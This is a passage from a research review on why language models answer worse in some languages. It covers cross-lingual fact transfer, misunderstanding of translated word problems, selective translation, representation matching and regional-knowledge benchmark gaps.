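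Changing the language also improved accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covers in every test language, from an average of 54.8% for direct answers to 74.4% for 13 attempts in chosen languages. A model can therefore have trouble recalling a fact even when its training data probably included that fact in the language of the question.

Other experiments suggest that many facts don't transfer between languages at all. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained small bilingual models on invented facts. Training on a fact in one language improved recall in the other only 0.9% to 5.9% as much as training on it in that other language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), most facts that a model had learned in English were unavailable in Persian. As with a misunderstood question, combining more Persian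 answers would not recover such a fact, but asking in English would.

### When the question is the obstacle

School word problems are a cleaner test of comprehension because each one contains the facts needed to solve it. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* divides the task into understanding the question, reasoning about it in English, and writing the answer in the user's language.

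To test understanding, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence that gave the original English version of the question. To test writing, they marked the answer in the reasoning instead of the one in the final response. They calculated the contribution of misunderstanding as:

½ × [(score with English − original score) + (score with both changes − score with the answer taken from the reasoning)]

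This averages the effect of adding the English question with and without the other change. On the easiest problems, misunderstanding accounts for about 59 points of the 67-point gap between Qwen3-4B's English and Swahili scores, and writing accounts for about 2. The researchers attribute the remaining 6 to reasoning, which they did not test directly.

Adding the English question raised Qwen3-4B's score by 17.8 points in Telugu, 11.2 in Bengali, 6.2 in Japanese and 1.6 in German. The Swahili results for five models show how the effect changes with size:

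| Model | Swahili question | With the English question added | English question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2% | 67.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 88.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 88.8% | 96.0% |

The larger Qwen models needed less help with Swahili. Across the five models and ten languages, a model's performance in a language, relative to its best language, had a correlation of 0.951 with how well it translated that language into English.

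The method counts errors caused by faulty test translations as the model's own, because adding the English question would correct those errors too. These test problems overlap with MGSM, where Peter and colleagues found many faulty translations. But such faults can't explain most of the Swahili gap, since gpt-oss-20b solved 78.7% of the same problems without help.

### Translating only some questions

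A model that misunderstands a question often shows signs of it. In one Swahili problem, Qwen3-4B's reasoning includes "This is confusing", and the model ignores the condition that one orange is bad. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect such failures from the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. They trained it on problems that the model got wrong in another language but right once it had the question in English.

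In selective translation, GPT-4.1 translates only the questions that the classifier flags. Translating 19.3% of the easy mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 81.1% to 88.0%, while translating all of them raised it to 89.4%. On the study's science and engineering questions, taken from the lite version of MMLU-ProX, translating 20.8% raised the score from 72.7% to 74.3%, compared with 76.5% for full translation.

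Most of the benefit comes from knowing which languages the model handles poorly. The classifier flagged 86.4% of the Swahili mathematics problems but only 3.7% of the German ones. Always translating everything in Swahili and Telugu, two of the ten languages, would also mean translating 20% of the questions. The published scores imply that this rule would average 87.8% in mathematics, about the same as the classifier, and 74.9% in science and engineering, slightly better than the classifier. The classifier would be more useful where difficult questions are spread across many languages.

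### Matching the English representation

Each layer of a model turns text into lists of numbers, called internal representations. If a model represents a French sentence much as it represents the English translation, it may be able to use what it learned in English. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this one question at a time.

One example uses the text "I am a cat" with two possible endings, "Meow" and "Woof", and its French translation. In the simplest version of the test, the representations match if each English combination is closer to its own translation than to the French version with the other ending. The researchers compared questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in both languages with those it got right only in English. Matches were more common in the first group in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in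 only eight. The comparisons also overlap, because they apply three measures to the same 11 pairs of language and test. A right answer in the other language is therefore somewhat more likely when the representations match, but a match is far from a reliable predictor for a single question.

The result for whole languages is much stronger. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the model, between the best measure of similarity to English and reading scores across 44 languages. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers chose the best of many measures for each model. More training text may also give a language both better-matched representations and higher scores, without one causing the other.

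A second experiment by Ravisankar and colleagues tests cause more directly. They took 148 reading questions that Llama got right in English and wrong in Italian, and copied part of the English representation into the model while it processed the Italian version. At the most informative layer, 68.9% of the answers became correct. Some of these corrections could have come from copying a preference for a particular answer letter, so the researchers also copied the representation of an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the representation of the matching English question corrected the answer.

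The English representation can therefore fix many failures. But like an added translation, it may give the model both a better understanding of the question and part of the solution, so the experiment can't show which one the model lacked in Italian.

### Three kinds of question

In one of Diskind and colleagues' examples, a fact was available to the model, but the model did not reach it through English. The model was asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. It answered the University of Buenos Aires when it worked through English, but gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, when it worked through Spanish. The orange problem is different, because the model was given the numbers and missed a condition in the text.

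The clearest evidence on locally specific questions comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a new test of more than 220,000 examination questions originally written in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English and sorted them into four types by how much the answer depends on a region. The table gives the gaps for three of these types. Local facts are those documented mainly in local sources.

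| Model | Same answer everywhere | Widely documented regional facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −5.6 | −4.7 | −11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.7 | −3.6 | −9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | −2.1 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.3 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 5.9 |

The strongest models did better in the local language, especially on local facts. Part of this may come from errors in the English translations, which people did not fully check. Those errors might explain why these models also did better in the local language on questions whose answer is the same everywhere. But we would expect the extra advantage on local facts if models recall facts more easily in the language they learned them in. Llama's smaller gap on local facts is probably a floor effect, since it scored only 29.5% on them in the local languages, close to the 25%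 expected from guessing.

Some of this knowledge seems to be missing altogether. On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Some of these failures could be because the models learned incorrect answers.

The three explanations predict different category gaps:

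| Explanation | Where the gap should be large | Where it should be small |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nowhere, if the fact is missing in every language | Subjects that the model doesn't know even in English |
| Misunderstanding | Long or wordy questions in languages the model reads poorly | Questions made up mostly of numbers and symbols |
| Less reliable recall | Subjects in which the model is only fairly sure of the answer in its better language | Facts it is almost certain of |

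Qwen3-4B's mathematics results fit the second prediction. In Swahili, the model kept 30% of its English score on the easiest problems (about 88% words), 61% on the medium ones (about 46% words) and 53% on the hard ones (about 61% words), so it lost most where the problems were wordiest. Three groups of problems are too few to establish a pattern, and the groups also differ in difficulty.

For knowledge questions, adding an English translation isn't enough to tell whether the model misunderstood the question or failed to recall the answer. GPT-4o's large gap in microeconomics on AfriMMLU is an example. Missing knowledge can explain little of it, because the model did so well in English. Adding the English question would probably restore most of the lost points, but it would clarify the question and also make the answer easier to recall. A better test would leave the question in the African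 language and add an English passage containing the relevant economics, much as Goldman and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. If the gap closed, the model had mainly failed to recall the economics, whereas a remaining gap would mean it had probably misunderstood the question.
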